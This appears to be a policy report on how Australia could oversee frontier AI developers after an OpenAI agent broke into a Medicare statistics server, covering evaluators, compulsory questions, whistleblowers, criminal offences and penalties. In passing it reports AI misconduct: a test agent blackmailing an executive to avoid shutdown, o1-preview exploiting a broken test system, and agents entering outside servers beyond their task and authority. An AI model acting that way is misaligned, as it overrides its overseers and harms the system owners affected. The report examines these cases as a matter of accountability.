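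Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Charlton described an experiment in which an AI agent running a fictional company's email found that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model used blackmail in 96 per cent of trials. As Charlton acknowledged, the researchers had engineered the situation, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would do this in an ordinary office.

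Records of real activity help with both problems. An agent that broke into a government server during its ordinary work was not being tested, and its logs record what it did in a real situation. This is a strong argument for giving evaluators access to internal deployment and incident records instead of relying on tests of a finished model. Evaluators would still need artificial tests for dangers they must detect before a real case occurs, such as help with biological weapons.

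### Who pays, and who does the work

A company that pays its evaluators can choose not to hire them again. METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to do much of its work, so it isn't fully independent. Goodfire's position is more awkward because it will assess OpenAI's models while also helping OpenAI debug them with its commercial platform, and it could lose a valuable customer by publishing a harsh report. OpenAI's protocols cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest, which is a start, but the company wrote those rules for a voluntary scheme.

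The EU has stricter rules for yearly audits of the largest online platforms. The platform pays, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit during the previous year and must agree not to do so for a year afterwards. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Australia could copy these rules and go further by having the regulator choose the evaluator and charge the company. Then an evaluator who wanted more work would have to satisfy the regulator instead of the company.

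Finding enough people may be harder than finding the money, because few people have the necessary skills and the companies they would evaluate can usually pay them more. Apollo alone is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to examine one kind of risk. If Australia wanted a team of that size at five companies all year, it would need 30 evaluators. At an assumed cost of A$250,000 each, they would use up the institute's entire annual budget.

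The Australian Computer Society wants the government to set capability requirements for evaluators, according to Information Age. This would make it harder for a company to appoint a cheap auditor who approves whatever it provides, but would at first shrink an already small pool of candidates. Sharing evaluators with other countries would ease the shortage, but if they all relied on the same few organisations, a mistake in one team's methods could mislead several governments at once.

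### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Training methods are valuable to competitors, and someone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards. Everyone with access adds some risk, even if they are honest, because an attacker may steal their login details. Agents' logs can also contain customers' private information or describe weaknesses in other organisations' systems.

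These concerns justify controlling how evaluators work, but they don't justify keeping evaluators out. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure environment at its offices, where evaluators can examine material without taking copies away. An evaluator investigating the Medicare case would mainly need the agent's logs, the security team's alerts and interviews with a few staff, and probably wouldn't need the model's weights. Tests that require a model without safeguards are riskier, so it makes sense to limit them to a small team on isolated computers.

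As with incident reports, the regulator could confidentially receive the details left out of a public version. If the company chose what the regulator could read, officials would again be relying on the company's own account.

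## Published frameworks, compulsory questions, whistleblowers and foreign regulators

Evaluators can study only a few companies at a time, and for now they need each company's permission. Australian officials could also learn about a frontier company from the documents it publishes, its answers to compulsory questions, its staff, other governments, and the organisations its agents affect. These sources differ in what they can reveal and how much they depend on the company's honesty.

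### What companies publish

The government's November plan would make frontier companies publish safety and security frameworks, which set out their rules for handling dangerous models. Piper Alderman's summary of the plan does not mention system cards, which describe how a company tested a particular model and what it found.

System cards can include candid accounts of near misses. In 2024, OpenAI voluntarily published one in the card for its o1-preview model. The target in a hacking test had failed to start, and the model found a misconfigured part of the testing system, used it to launch a new copy of the target and read the answer from there.

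But companies usually write system cards for models they are about to release. The model that entered the Medicare portal was for internal use, so no customer would have expected one. A company can also decide that a release doesn't need a card, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. California now requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public doesn't see the summaries.

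Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how much a regulator could verify. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it relies on regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Some of its statements are much easier to check than others:

| What Anthropic states | Could an Australian regulator check it? |
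|---|---|
| It will publish a risk report every three to six months | Yes, from the publication dates |
| Its tests found a certain level of dangerous ability in a model | Partly: the AI Safety Institute could repeat some tests on a released model, but would need Anthropic's help to test it without safeguards |
| Outsiders will review some of its risk reports | Partly: the regulator could ask the reviewers what they saw |
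| It aims to keep central records of its important development work and search them for problems | Only by inspecting the records |
| Whether it would pause development depends on whether it has a significant lead over competitors | Hardly: the answer depends on other companies' unreleased models |

The regulator could check the publication dates from Canberra, but those dates are the least informative about safety. The goal of keeping central records is more valuable, because complete records would make it easier to answer an official's questions about an incident.

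Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate, but under version 3.0 it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The argument for this is that a cautious company that stops alone may lose its place to a careless one, but it also means a company can weaken its safeguards without breaking its framework. California requires large developers to publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. Australia could ask for notice before the change takes effect.

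OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports "harmonized frameworks for frontier lab transparency and accountability". Harmonizing frameworks has the same limit as aligning reporting rules. If every country copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, a company could comply everywhere with a framework that did not mention intrusions as small as the Medicare one.

### Questions a company has to answer

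An information-gathering notice is a legal demand for specific answers or documents by a deadline. It lets the regulator choose the subject, which a company otherwise does for itself when it writes a framework. Australia's eSafety Commissioner has sent such notices to technology companies since 2022. They work roughly like this:

1. The Commissioner chooses a service and the parts of the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations to ask about. These are standards for how online services should protect users.
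2. The company receives detailed questions and a deadline, usually several weeks away.
3. The Commissioner checks the answers for gaps and publishes a report, leaving out material that should stay confidential.
4. If the company doesn't answer properly, the Commissioner can issue a warning or a fine, or ask the Federal Court for a larger penalty.

In a January 2024 report on companies' answers, the Commissioner disclosed that X, formerly Twitter, had cut its trust and safety engineers from 279 to 55 after Elon Musk bought the company. In the Commissioner's March 2025 report, Google disclosed 258 complaints from users that its Gemini model had produced suspected terrorist or violent extremist material, and 86 about suspected child abuse material. Google had no obvious commercial reason to volunteer those figures, though they don't show how many of the complaints were correct. In October 2025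 the Commissioner sent notices to four providers of AI companion chatbots, including Character.AI, about how they protected children.

X's case also shows how long a determined company can resist a regulator. In February 2023 the Commissioner sent Twitter a notice asking how it dealt with child sexual abuse material, with answers due about five weeks later. Before the deadline, Twitter merged into another company, X Corp. The Commissioner found that X had left some questions blank and given incomplete or inaccurate answers to others, and in October 2023 fined it A$610,500. X didn't pay. It argued in the Federal Court that the notice had gone to a company that no longer existed. The court rejected this argument in October 2024, and the Full Court dismissed X's appeal in July 2025, 28 months after the answers were due.

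The litigation supports using notices against foreign companies, because X could not escape the duty through a merger. In a separate case, the Federal Court declined to extend an order requiring X to remove material worldwide, but answering questions is less intrusive than that. Still, 28 months is far too long for a regulator trying to find out whether an agent still has access to a server. Parliament could make companies answer urgent questions while a court considers their objections.

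The Commissioner's notices would not have helped much in the Medicare case, because they cover online services, not internal research. The competition regulator can demand documents when it suspects a breach of consumer law, but no consumer had bought anything from this agent. The new AI safety regulator would therefore need its own power to demand information. Piper Alderman's list of the six proposed duties doesn't include a general duty to answer the regulator's questions, though the other duties would be hard to enforce without one.

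The power would work best with precise questions. If an official asks whether a company knows of any serious incidents, the company can reply that it has found no evidence of one. The official would learn more by requesting every alert since 1 June in which an agent may have entered an outside system without permission, with the date of the alert, the date someone first read it and the owner of the system. The company would then have to reveal whether it had unread alerts, and the official could compare the answer with the logs.

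If a regulator had sent that question to every frontier company on 31 July, the day after Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins, and allowed five weeks, the answers would have been due on 4 September. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, so it would have had to include the incident in its answer. Services Australia would have heard only six days earlier than it did. A shorter deadline would have helped more, but a notice is mainly a way to find out what a company has missed or withheld.

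The European Commission sent its first information requests to AI developers in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. Under the AI Act, a request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline and the possible fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission can ask for documents about how a company trained and tested a model. If these aren't enough to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model, including by accessing source code.

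This is much closer to what an Australian AI regulator would need than a notice about online safety. It also deals better with vague answers, because the Commission can examine the model instead of sending more questions. But European officials must protect confidential information, so Australia can't assume they will pass on a company's reply. The Commission also asks about duties under European law, which may not cover an experimental agent that enters a server in Australia.

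### What staff can disclose

A whistleblower can tell a regulator about something it didn't know to ask about. In August 2026, members of OpenAI's security team knew about the Medicare intrusion and Australian officials did not. An employee who thought the company was taking too long could have warned someone outside it, but would have risked losing their job.

Australia's corporate whistleblower law, part of the Corporations Act, covers a company's current and former employees and officers, its suppliers and their staff, and the relatives of all these people. A whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct or an improper state of affairs, which can include conduct that endangers the public. The law protects the whistleblower's identity, shields them from legal liability for making the disclosure and lets them seek compensation if the company retaliates.

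The law applies to foreign corporations as well as Australian ones, so its wording may cover OpenAI's parent company. Someone who works in OpenAI's Australian business has the clearest claim. An engineer in San Francisco would have a weaker claim, because an Australian court would have to decide whether the law protects a person hired, working and perhaps dismissed in another country. Even if the engineer won, making the company pay might be difficult.

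The engineer would also have to choose the right recipient. The Act protects disclosures to the corporate regulator ASIC, the banking regulator APRA, certain people within the company, and a lawyer giving advice about the whistleblower law. It doesn't name Services Australia or the AI Safety Institute, the two bodies that could have made the best use of the information. A whistleblower can go to a journalist or member of parliament in the public interest, but must first tell a regulator and wait at least 90 days. An engineer who told ASIC on 12 August would have had to wait until 10 November, when the breach had already been public for almost seven weeks. A faster emergency route exists only where there is a substantial and imminent danger to people's health or safety or to the environment.

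California's SB 53 is better suited to AI companies in some ways and narrower in others. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the state's attorney-general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer:

- poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
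- has broken the state's frontier AI law

A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This could help an engineer whose manager doesn't respond to a concern.

The Medicare intrusion was too minor to meet California's test of catastrophic risk. An employee could still report that the company had broken the state's law, SB 53, for example by lying about whether it followed its published framework. But SB 53 wouldn't protect that employee for emailing the Australian government, and it doesn't cover contractors or most engineers in other teams. California's general whistleblower law protects more people, but they usually have to suspect that someone has broken a law.

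Australia could fill part of this gap by making the new regulator an approved recipient of disclosures and stating that foreign staff and contractors qualify when a disclosure concerns Australian systems. The Rapid Review's fourth recommendation, which Bot Mutiny quotes, may offer a way to do this if the "others" it mentions alongside AI developers include employees. But the recommendation is about protecting a company's report from regulators, and employees need a very different kind of protection, from the company itself.

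Whistleblowing will never be a routine source of information, because many people will decide that the personal risk is too high. Those who do come forward see only part of what happens in a company and may misunderstand it, so investigators need a way to check their tips. This is another reason for a regulator to have the power to demand records.

### What other governments know

Australia's formal partnerships mainly concern testing and security threats. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, says the AI Safety Institute is collaborating with the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. This can help a small institute judge a model's abilities, but better testing methods don't reveal what a company's agents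 have recently done.

The Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which joins Australia with Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, has more access to secrets. On 22 June, three days after the Medicare intrusion, its cyber agencies warned that AI was speeding up attacks so much that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months, according to ASD's summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026). The warning was sound, but nothing in the summary suggests that the agencies knew an agent had broken into an Australian government server.

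By October, the Signals Directorate had added accidental attacks to its concerns. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* quotes the agency's annual report on new threats from "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing". The agency had issued more than 4,400 warnings about potentially malicious activity in a year, up 80 per cent. This shows that it can send warnings on a large scale once it has information, but not that an ally would have supplied the information in the Medicare case.

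The United States may give even a close ally less information than usual when it is worried about its own security. Toby Murray, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Melbourne, notes that the June warning came little more than a week after the US government, fearing misuse by foreign adversaries, caused Anthropic to block access to its most advanced models. A written agreement to pass on any incident affecting the other country's systems would be more dependable than general promises to cooperate, particularly if it set a deadline.

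Australian agencies also have to make themselves easy to reach. According to HeadTopics, the Rapid Review recommended clearer escalation rules, but these will help only if warnings reach the right people. One inexpensive measure is a *security.txt* file, a short text file at a standard address on a website that tells people where to report a weakness. If an agent behaved badly on the site, its developer's software could look up the file immediately. The file would need to list a phone number for urgent cases and an inbox that staff check more than once a day, unlike the one that received OpenAI's email.

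### What the affected organisation can detect

The owner of a server can discover an intrusion without the developer's help. Servers usually log each request they receive, and security software can raise an alert when a public website starts running commands or creating files. The Medicare agent ran commands and, according to an OpenAI email quoted by Information Age, created "a small test file on the server" and read it back. Services Australia has a 24-hour security operations centre but did not detect the intrusion.

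A 2024 ANAO audit had already found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only partly effective. Old systems make incidents harder to manage because they may lack modern monitoring. After the breach, Home Affairs ordered a government-wide count of such systems, due within six months, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months*. Information Age reports that Gallagher also asked for the portal's data to move to data.gov.au, a better-protected government site. According to HeadTopics, the government plans to disconnect systems that don't need the internet. Monitoring will still matter for a statistics portal because it has to stay online.

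OpenAI argues that everyone from AI developers to users should have to secure the systems they control. That is reasonable for Services Australia, a large agency whose server had a weakness, but it shouldn't shift responsibility for the agent's conduct to Services Australia. Murray warns against deploying "a robot guard dog to defend an unlocked door" and argues that organisations should start with the basics, such as knowing which systems are exposed and repairing them quickly.

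If Services Australia had kept its logs for 60 days, it would have deleted those from 19 June by 18 August, more than three weeks before the email. If it had kept them for 90 days, it would have had them until 17 September, six days after staff read the email. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga recommends keeping logs for longer. He notes that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a break-in by Gemini. His company sells security services, but these delays support his advice.

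The same article criticises the guidance on AI incidents that three US government agencies published in October for being written mainly for developers and those who deploy their agents. By the author's count, about half of the agent incidents that companies had disclosed reached an outside organisation. He recommends that such organisations treat an agent's account of its actions as an unverified claim and keep their own logs where agents can't alter them. Such logs would have given Services Australia better evidence for checking OpenAI's statements, though server logs can't show why the agent acted as it did.

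Research groups such as Transluce can sometimes help too, but neither they nor server owners can easily tell whose agent they have found. OpenAI's public ChatGPT agent digitally signs its web requests, so a site can confirm where they came from. If Australia required the same of experimental agents that use the internet, a victim could check its own logs to identify the developer. An agent could still escape this check by finding a way to send unsigned requests, so a missing signature wouldn't prove that the visitor was human.

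### Which channel for which fact

| Channel | Past incidents | Model capabilities | Internal safeguards | Management decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Only those the company includes | Good for released models, if the tests were sound | Show what the company promises | Show the final policy, seldom the argument behind it |
| Compulsory questions | Good, if the company kept records | Test results, including for internal models | Alerts, staffing and security records | Emails and minutes, if the power covers them |
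| Whistleblowers | Can reveal incidents nobody has reported | Occasional warnings about unreleased models | Good for ignored alerts and broken rules | Often the best early source |
| Other governments | Depends on what they know and will share | Good, through joint testing | Limited, unless they have inspected the company | Very little |
| Affected organisations | Good for what an agent did on their systems | Show only what it managed to do there | Almost nothing | Nothing |

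In the Medicare case, a good server log could have revealed the intrusion on the day it happened. But the regulator would need internal messages, or someone who was present at the discussions, to find out why nobody wrote to Services Australia until September even though OpenAI's security team knew in August.

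## Penalties and criminal liability

Prosecutors have charged nobody over the Medicare intrusion. The police never received a formal report of a crime, and the federal hacking offence that best fits the facts requires that someone intended the access. When an AI agent breaks into a server while looking for public statistics, there may be nobody who intended it to do so. The government is considering new criminal offences for AI companies, alongside the civil penalty powers it has promised the new regulator.

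### What the police said

In September, ministers spoke as if charges were possible. Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. ITPro reported that Marles thought the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, and that a taskforce would consider referring it to the police.

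Kate Chaney, an independent MP, raised the case at a hearing of the parliamentary inquiry in October. The Australian Federal Police replied in early November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation. It saw "no identified need for further law enforcement action at this stage", according to Information Age.

The reply explains what the police did. It is not a finding that OpenAI acted lawfully, which would require testing the evidence against the elements of an offence. Some press reports miss this distinction. HeadTopics writes that the agent accessed the data without breaking any current law. The headline of Qubit's Hungarian report, *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), says the break-in is not a crime under present law, but the text relays the ABC's more cautious view that OpenAI had probably not committed one. On 10 November, when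 reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

As the victim, Services Australia could have made the formal report itself. In September it refused to say whether it would go to the police, because investigations were still under way. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a guide by the law firm Sparke Helmore, mentions referral to law enforcement as an option for more serious breaches. The damage in this case was minor, which may help explain why nobody made a referral.

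California's authorities have been more active. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announces that state attorney-general Rob Bonta has subpoenaed the company for information about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. He had already opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Bonta argues that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing. The subpoena lets investigators obtain evidence that the Australian police never sought, though it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law.

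### What the hacking offence requires

Blaine Hattie, a lawyer at Sutton Laurence King Lawyers, told Information Age that the relevant federal offence would be unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. He could not say whether anyone had committed it. The offence is in section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, the main federal criminal statute, and a prosecutor would have to prove all of the following beyond reasonable doubt:

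| Element | What it means | The Medicare intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Access to restricted data, or modification of it | An access control protected the data, and the accused's conduct substantially contributed to the access | Probably met: OpenAI ran the agent, which read non-public files |
| No authority | The accused had no right to cause the access | OpenAI has conceded this |
| Intention | The accused meant to cause the access, or was aware that it would happen in the ordinary course of events | OpenAI denies it |
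| Knowledge | The accused knew that the access was unauthorised | OpenAI says it discovered the activity only in August |

OpenAI admitted in September that its models had accessed Australian sites "in ways they were not authorised to". But knowing this in September doesn't satisfy the fourth element, which concerns what the accused knew when the access took place. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) quotes the company's denial of intent: "We did not intend for this activity to occur".

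A more serious offence covers unauthorised changes to data and carries a maximum of ten years in prison. The accused need only have been reckless about damaging the data's reliability, security or operation, meaning that they knew of a substantial risk and took it without justification. This offence might fit the Medicare case better because the agent wrote files to the server, but the accused must still have known that the change was unauthorised, and a small test file may not have put anything at risk.

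Even a conviction would have cost OpenAI little. The basic access offence carries up to two years in prison. For a company, the general rules convert that to a maximum fine of 600 penalty units, or A$198,000 at the June rate.

### Where an agent breaks the chain

The Criminal Code has rules for attributing a person's conduct and state of mind to a company. A company is responsible for what its employees, agents and officers do within the scope of their work or authority. An "agent" here is someone with authority to act for the company, and software doesn't qualify. A prosecution could still succeed, because the OpenAI employees who started the run arguably contributed enough to the access themselves.

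The prosecutor must then show that the company authorised or permitted the offence. There are several ways to do this:

- the board of directors carried out the conduct, or authorised or permitted it, with the necessary state of mind
- a senior manager did the same, unless the company had taken proper care to prevent it
- the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question
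- the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey that law

In the Medicare case, criminal liability doesn't reach OpenAI because the element of intention is missing. OpenAI's staff gave the model a question about spending on skin medicines and expected it to use published figures. The agent bypassed the portal's restrictions on its own, but it is not a legal person, so the law doesn't recognise any intention or knowledge on its part that could be attributed to the company. This is why Hattie called agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind".

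If an engineer had watched the agent get past the restrictions and let it continue, a person would have known about the access as it happened. The company might then be liable if the engineer was senior enough, or if managers had taught staff to ignore such behaviour. The rules on corporate culture could help a prosecutor most because they don't depend on finding one guilty manager, but prosecutors have rarely used them. To do so, they would need evidence such as earlier alerts that staff had read and dismissed.

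Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, argues in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy always starts with the tasks, tools and access that people give it. This is a good answer to the claim that the agent acted alone. It shows that OpenAI helped cause the intrusion, but not that anyone at the company intended it.

Recklessness would be easier to prove than intention. IT-Online reports that OpenAI ran the model without the full safeguards of its public products and gave it live internet access. Dana McKay of RMIT University thinks it "a bit disingenuous" to call the behaviour misaligned, since developers build these models to overcome obstacles. But recklessness is not enough for the basic access offence, and the Code doesn't let a prosecutor prove the required fault by showing that the board or a senior manager was reckless.

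American lawyers anticipated the same difficulty. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter* uses the example of a struggling hospital that lets an AI agent choose billing codes and send invoices. It predicts that prosecutors will find it hard to prove the guilty state of mind that most crimes require, and suggests they may turn to civil laws instead.

### Two possible new crimes

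The Rapid Review's two options for criminal law were penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a separate offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The Attorney-General's Department and Home Affairs will work on both options with the federal police, according to HeadTopics.

The first option would build on the new safety duties. A company that missed a reporting deadline might pay a civil penalty, while one that repeatedly ignored the regulator's orders or falsified its agents' logs could face prosecution. This avoids the problem of the agent's state of mind, because the crime would be the conduct of people at the company who knew the rule. The government would still have to define "egregious". OpenAI's 30-day delay would probably not count as egregious if its staff were checking the facts, as the company says, but it might if they were waiting for a more convenient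 time.

Under the second option, which Information Age quotes, a developer would commit a crime if its model engaged in "harmful conduct" and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes the offence as a potential world first. It would be new for AI, but Australia already has a similar offence for bribery.

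### What the bribery offence does

A law in force since September 2024 makes a company criminally liable if one of its associates bribes a foreign official for the company's profit or gain. An associate can be an employee, contractor, subsidiary or anyone else who performs services for the company. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the directors knew about the bribe. The company has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent such bribery, such as training, checks on business partners and a way for staff to report concerns. The maximum fine is at least A$33 million, and it can reach 10 per cent of annual turnover if a court can't determine how much the company gained.

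This puts the burden on the party with the best evidence. A mining company knows how it vetted the consultant it hired to obtain a permit abroad, but a prosecutor may not.

Parliament couldn't create an AI offence simply by replacing "associate" with "AI agent" in the bribery offence, because that offence depends on a person having paid a bribe with the intention that bribery law requires. An AI offence would have to define the harmful conduct without reference to anyone's state of mind, for example as unauthorised access to a computer system.

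The review's summary also differs from the bribery law on who has to prove what:

| Question in court | If Parliament follows the bribery law | On the review's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company develop the model? | The prosecutor proves it | The prosecutor proves it |
| Did the model engage in harmful conduct? | The prosecutor proves it | The prosecutor proves it |
| Did the company do enough to prevent it? | The company must prove that it probably did | The prosecutor apparently must prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that it did not |

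The burden of proof in the last row could decide many cases, since the developer holds most of the evidence about safeguards. The row's wording is only a summary, and a bill could move the burden to the company.

### The Medicare case under such an offence

A prosecutor would start with OpenAI's records of the run, which show that its model ran commands on the server and retrieved internal files, and would then show that precautions were available. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that prevention could be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the environments concerned. This doesn't prove that failing to block access in June was unreasonable, but it makes it harder to argue that the measure was impractical.

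The company could reply that the task was harmless and called for public information, and that nobody had told the model to break in. It could add that the Hugging Face attack, which prompted its review, came three weeks after the Medicare intrusion. The prosecutor's best response would be OpenAI's own 2024 account of a model that used a misconfigured testing system to get an answer. The company knew from this that a model might work around a broken task, though not necessarily that it would enter someone else's server. The same intrusion would be much harder to defend today.

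It is equally unclear whether the intrusion counts as "harm". The agent took no patient records, and ministers called the damage minor. If the offence required financial loss or injury, it might not cover the incident that prompted it. But if any unauthorised access counted, a company could face a criminal trial because an agent opened a badly protected file. A threshold such as serious disruption or the exposure of sensitive data would be more sensible, with civil penalties for lesser intrusions.

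Edison notes in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* that the government has not defined how much knowledge or negligence the offence would require. It must also decide who would be liable when a customer uses someone else's model. The review's wording suggests the developer would be, even if the customer had switched off the safeguards. A new offence would be unlikely to cover conduct in June, since Parliament rarely makes criminal law retrospective.

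### Penalties short of prosecution

A civil case needs proof only on the balance of probabilities, and Parliament can write the duty so that the company's state of mind doesn't matter. That makes civil penalties the more practical choice for most failures. The regulator could use several tools:

| Tool | Where it would work well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | Late reports and missing documents | A large company may treat it as a cost of business |
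| Fine based on turnover | Serious failures by large companies | Disputes over which revenue counts |
| Court-enforceable undertaking, a promise that the regulator can ask a court to enforce | Repairing a particular weakness, with outside checks | The regulator may settle for too little |
| Suspension of a service | A product that remains dangerous | Cuts off customers who did nothing wrong |
| Liability of executives | Decisions that a named person made or ignored | May fall on a junior manager, or discourage frank records |

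An undertaking would have suited the Medicare case. OpenAI could have promised to keep experimental agents off the live internet until an independent expert had tested its monitoring. The company made many such changes voluntarily, but no Australian court can enforce them.

Suspension would have been a poor fit because the model was not a service. Blocking ChatGPT in Australia would have put pressure on OpenAI without stopping an experiment in the United States. The Cyber Security Act 2024 already gives the Australian government a graduated version of this power over smart devices. Officials can issue a compliance notice, then a stop notice, then a recall notice, and can tell the public if a company ignores the recall. A similar sequence for AI would let the regulator order a repair before taking a product away from users.

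Qubit reports that Walsh told the Guardian fines don't deter very rich technology companies and that their executives should face criminal liability. Australia has a milder model in banking, where senior executives have personal duties for the areas they run. If they breach those duties, the bank may have to cut their bonuses, and regulators can disqualify them from such roles. Under a comparable rule, the executive responsible for OpenAI's research environments would have had to show that they took reasonable steps to contain its agents. This would be quicker than a criminal trial and would hold accountable the person who could have changed the practice.

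### A fixed cap against a share of revenue

Suppose the law sets the maximum penalty at either A$50 million or 5 per cent of global annual revenue. The companies in this table are invented.

| Company | Global revenue | Fixed cap | 5 per cent of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | A$40 billion | A$50 million | A$2 billion |
| Medium-sized developer | A$1 billion | A$50 million | A$50 million |
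| Start-up with a powerful model | A$20 million | A$50 million | A$1 million |

The large developer earns A$50 million, the fixed cap, in about 11 hours. If keeping its agents offline would cost it A$100 million in delayed research, the cap wouldn't change its decision even if the regulator were certain to catch it. With a maximum of A$2 billion, keeping the agents offline becomes cheaper once the chance of paying the full penalty exceeds 5 per cent.

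A penalty based only on a percentage of turnover is too weak for a start-up, which may have little revenue but a dangerous model. The Digital Duty of Care solves this by setting the maximum penalty at the greater of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover. The European Union uses the same method for general-purpose models, with amounts of €15 million and 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. California caps penalties at US$1 million per violation, which would be negligible for a large developer.

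The law also has to specify whose revenue counts. If the large developer's Australian subsidiary earned A$500 million, 5 per cent of local revenue would be only A$25 million. The law should also specify whether an agent's intrusions into ten servers count as one breach or ten, since applying a fixed cap to each intrusion would allow ten times the maximum penalty. These figures are maximums, and a judge would normally set a much lower penalty for a first breach that did little damage. Collecting a penalty from a company based abroad can also be difficult.

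### Objections to punishing developers

Heavy penalties may discourage companies from reporting incidents. The risk is greater with criminal liability, since an early and incomplete report could be used in a prosecution. Limited-use protection would help, and courts could give lower sentences for prompt reporting. Executive liability makes it harder to get information, because individuals in Australia, unlike companies, can generally refuse to give answers that would incriminate them. If engineers fear prosecution, investigators may not hear from the people who best understand what an AI agent did. Parliament could require them to answer and bar the use of those answers against them, as it does for transport accidents.

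Critics of the proposed offence can also object that "reasonable steps" is too vague for a criminal law, especially when the technology changes every few months. Australian workplace safety law relies on a similar standard, requiring employers to do what is reasonably practicable, but factory owners have decades of cases and codes of practice to guide them, which AI developers lack. The bribery law deals with this problem by requiring the government to publish guidance on adequate procedures. Guidance for AI would need to cover at least internet access, monitoring and the response to alerts. Following it shouldn't be a complete defence, because a new kind of agent could make the guidance obsolete.

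Unforeseeable behaviour is a harder problem. Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Taken literally, this would punish a developer for an ability that no competent tester could have found. A test of reasonable steps is fairer because it depends on whether the company prepared for a known type of failure. The company would need to know that agents sometimes get around obstacles, which developers now test for, but not that a question about skin medicines would lead to a Medicare server. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, and the company scrapped the model's planned October release.

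Some security specialists doubt that prosecution would achieve much. Andrew Kay, of the security company Illumio, told Information Age that the threat of it had "not markedly prevented much" in cybersecurity so far. But that experience is largely with criminals who hide their identity and may live beyond the reach of the police. A frontier company has a public name, a legal department and customers to lose, so it has more reason to respond to a credible threat. The Greens senator David Shoebridge thinks the government has yet to make a credible threat. He called the November package a surrender to the technology industry, because ministers had promised only to consider its toughest measures.

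## How far Australia can reach companies based abroad

The companies that would face these penalties make most of their decisions in the United States, where an Australian regulator can't enter an office or take money from a bank account. Parliament can still pass laws that apply to them. Australian courts have enforced several such laws against American technology companies, though it is much harder to make a company obey when it has little to lose in Australia.

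### When an Australian law binds a foreign company

Parliament can regulate conduct overseas, but courts presume that it hasn't done so unless the wording is clear. The Online Safety Act expressly extends to acts outside Australia. Hearsay, a journal for Queensland barristers, notes that the Act applies to platforms people can use in Australia even if the company is based elsewhere.

Many other laws depend on whether a company "carries on business in Australia". Courts generally look for repeated commercial activity in the country, and a company can meet the test without a local office. Valve, the American owner of the Steam games store, met it by selling games online to Australians, who held about 2.2 million accounts, and by keeping servers in the country. The Full Federal Court confirmed this in 2017 and upheld Valve's A$3 million penalty for misleading customers about refunds.

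The closest precedent for the Medicare intrusion involves Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that collected photographs of people from the internet. In 2023 a tribunal found that Clearview carried on business in Australia because its software repeatedly took images from servers there. OpenAI's agents also collected material from Australian servers to help develop a commercial product. The precedent is imperfect because the tribunal was applying privacy law and its decisions don't bind the courts.

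The Clearview case also shows that a legal victory can achieve little. In 2021 the privacy commissioner ordered the company to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it held. In August 2024 the commissioner's office decided not to pursue the matter further, although it was unclear whether Clearview had complied.

### Delivering notices and collecting money

A foreign company that carries on business in Australia must generally register with the corporate regulator and appoint a local agent, who can receive legal documents. If an American company has no agent, court papers can be sent through the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering documents abroad, but this can take months. A law on AI incidents would need a faster method, such as delivery by email.

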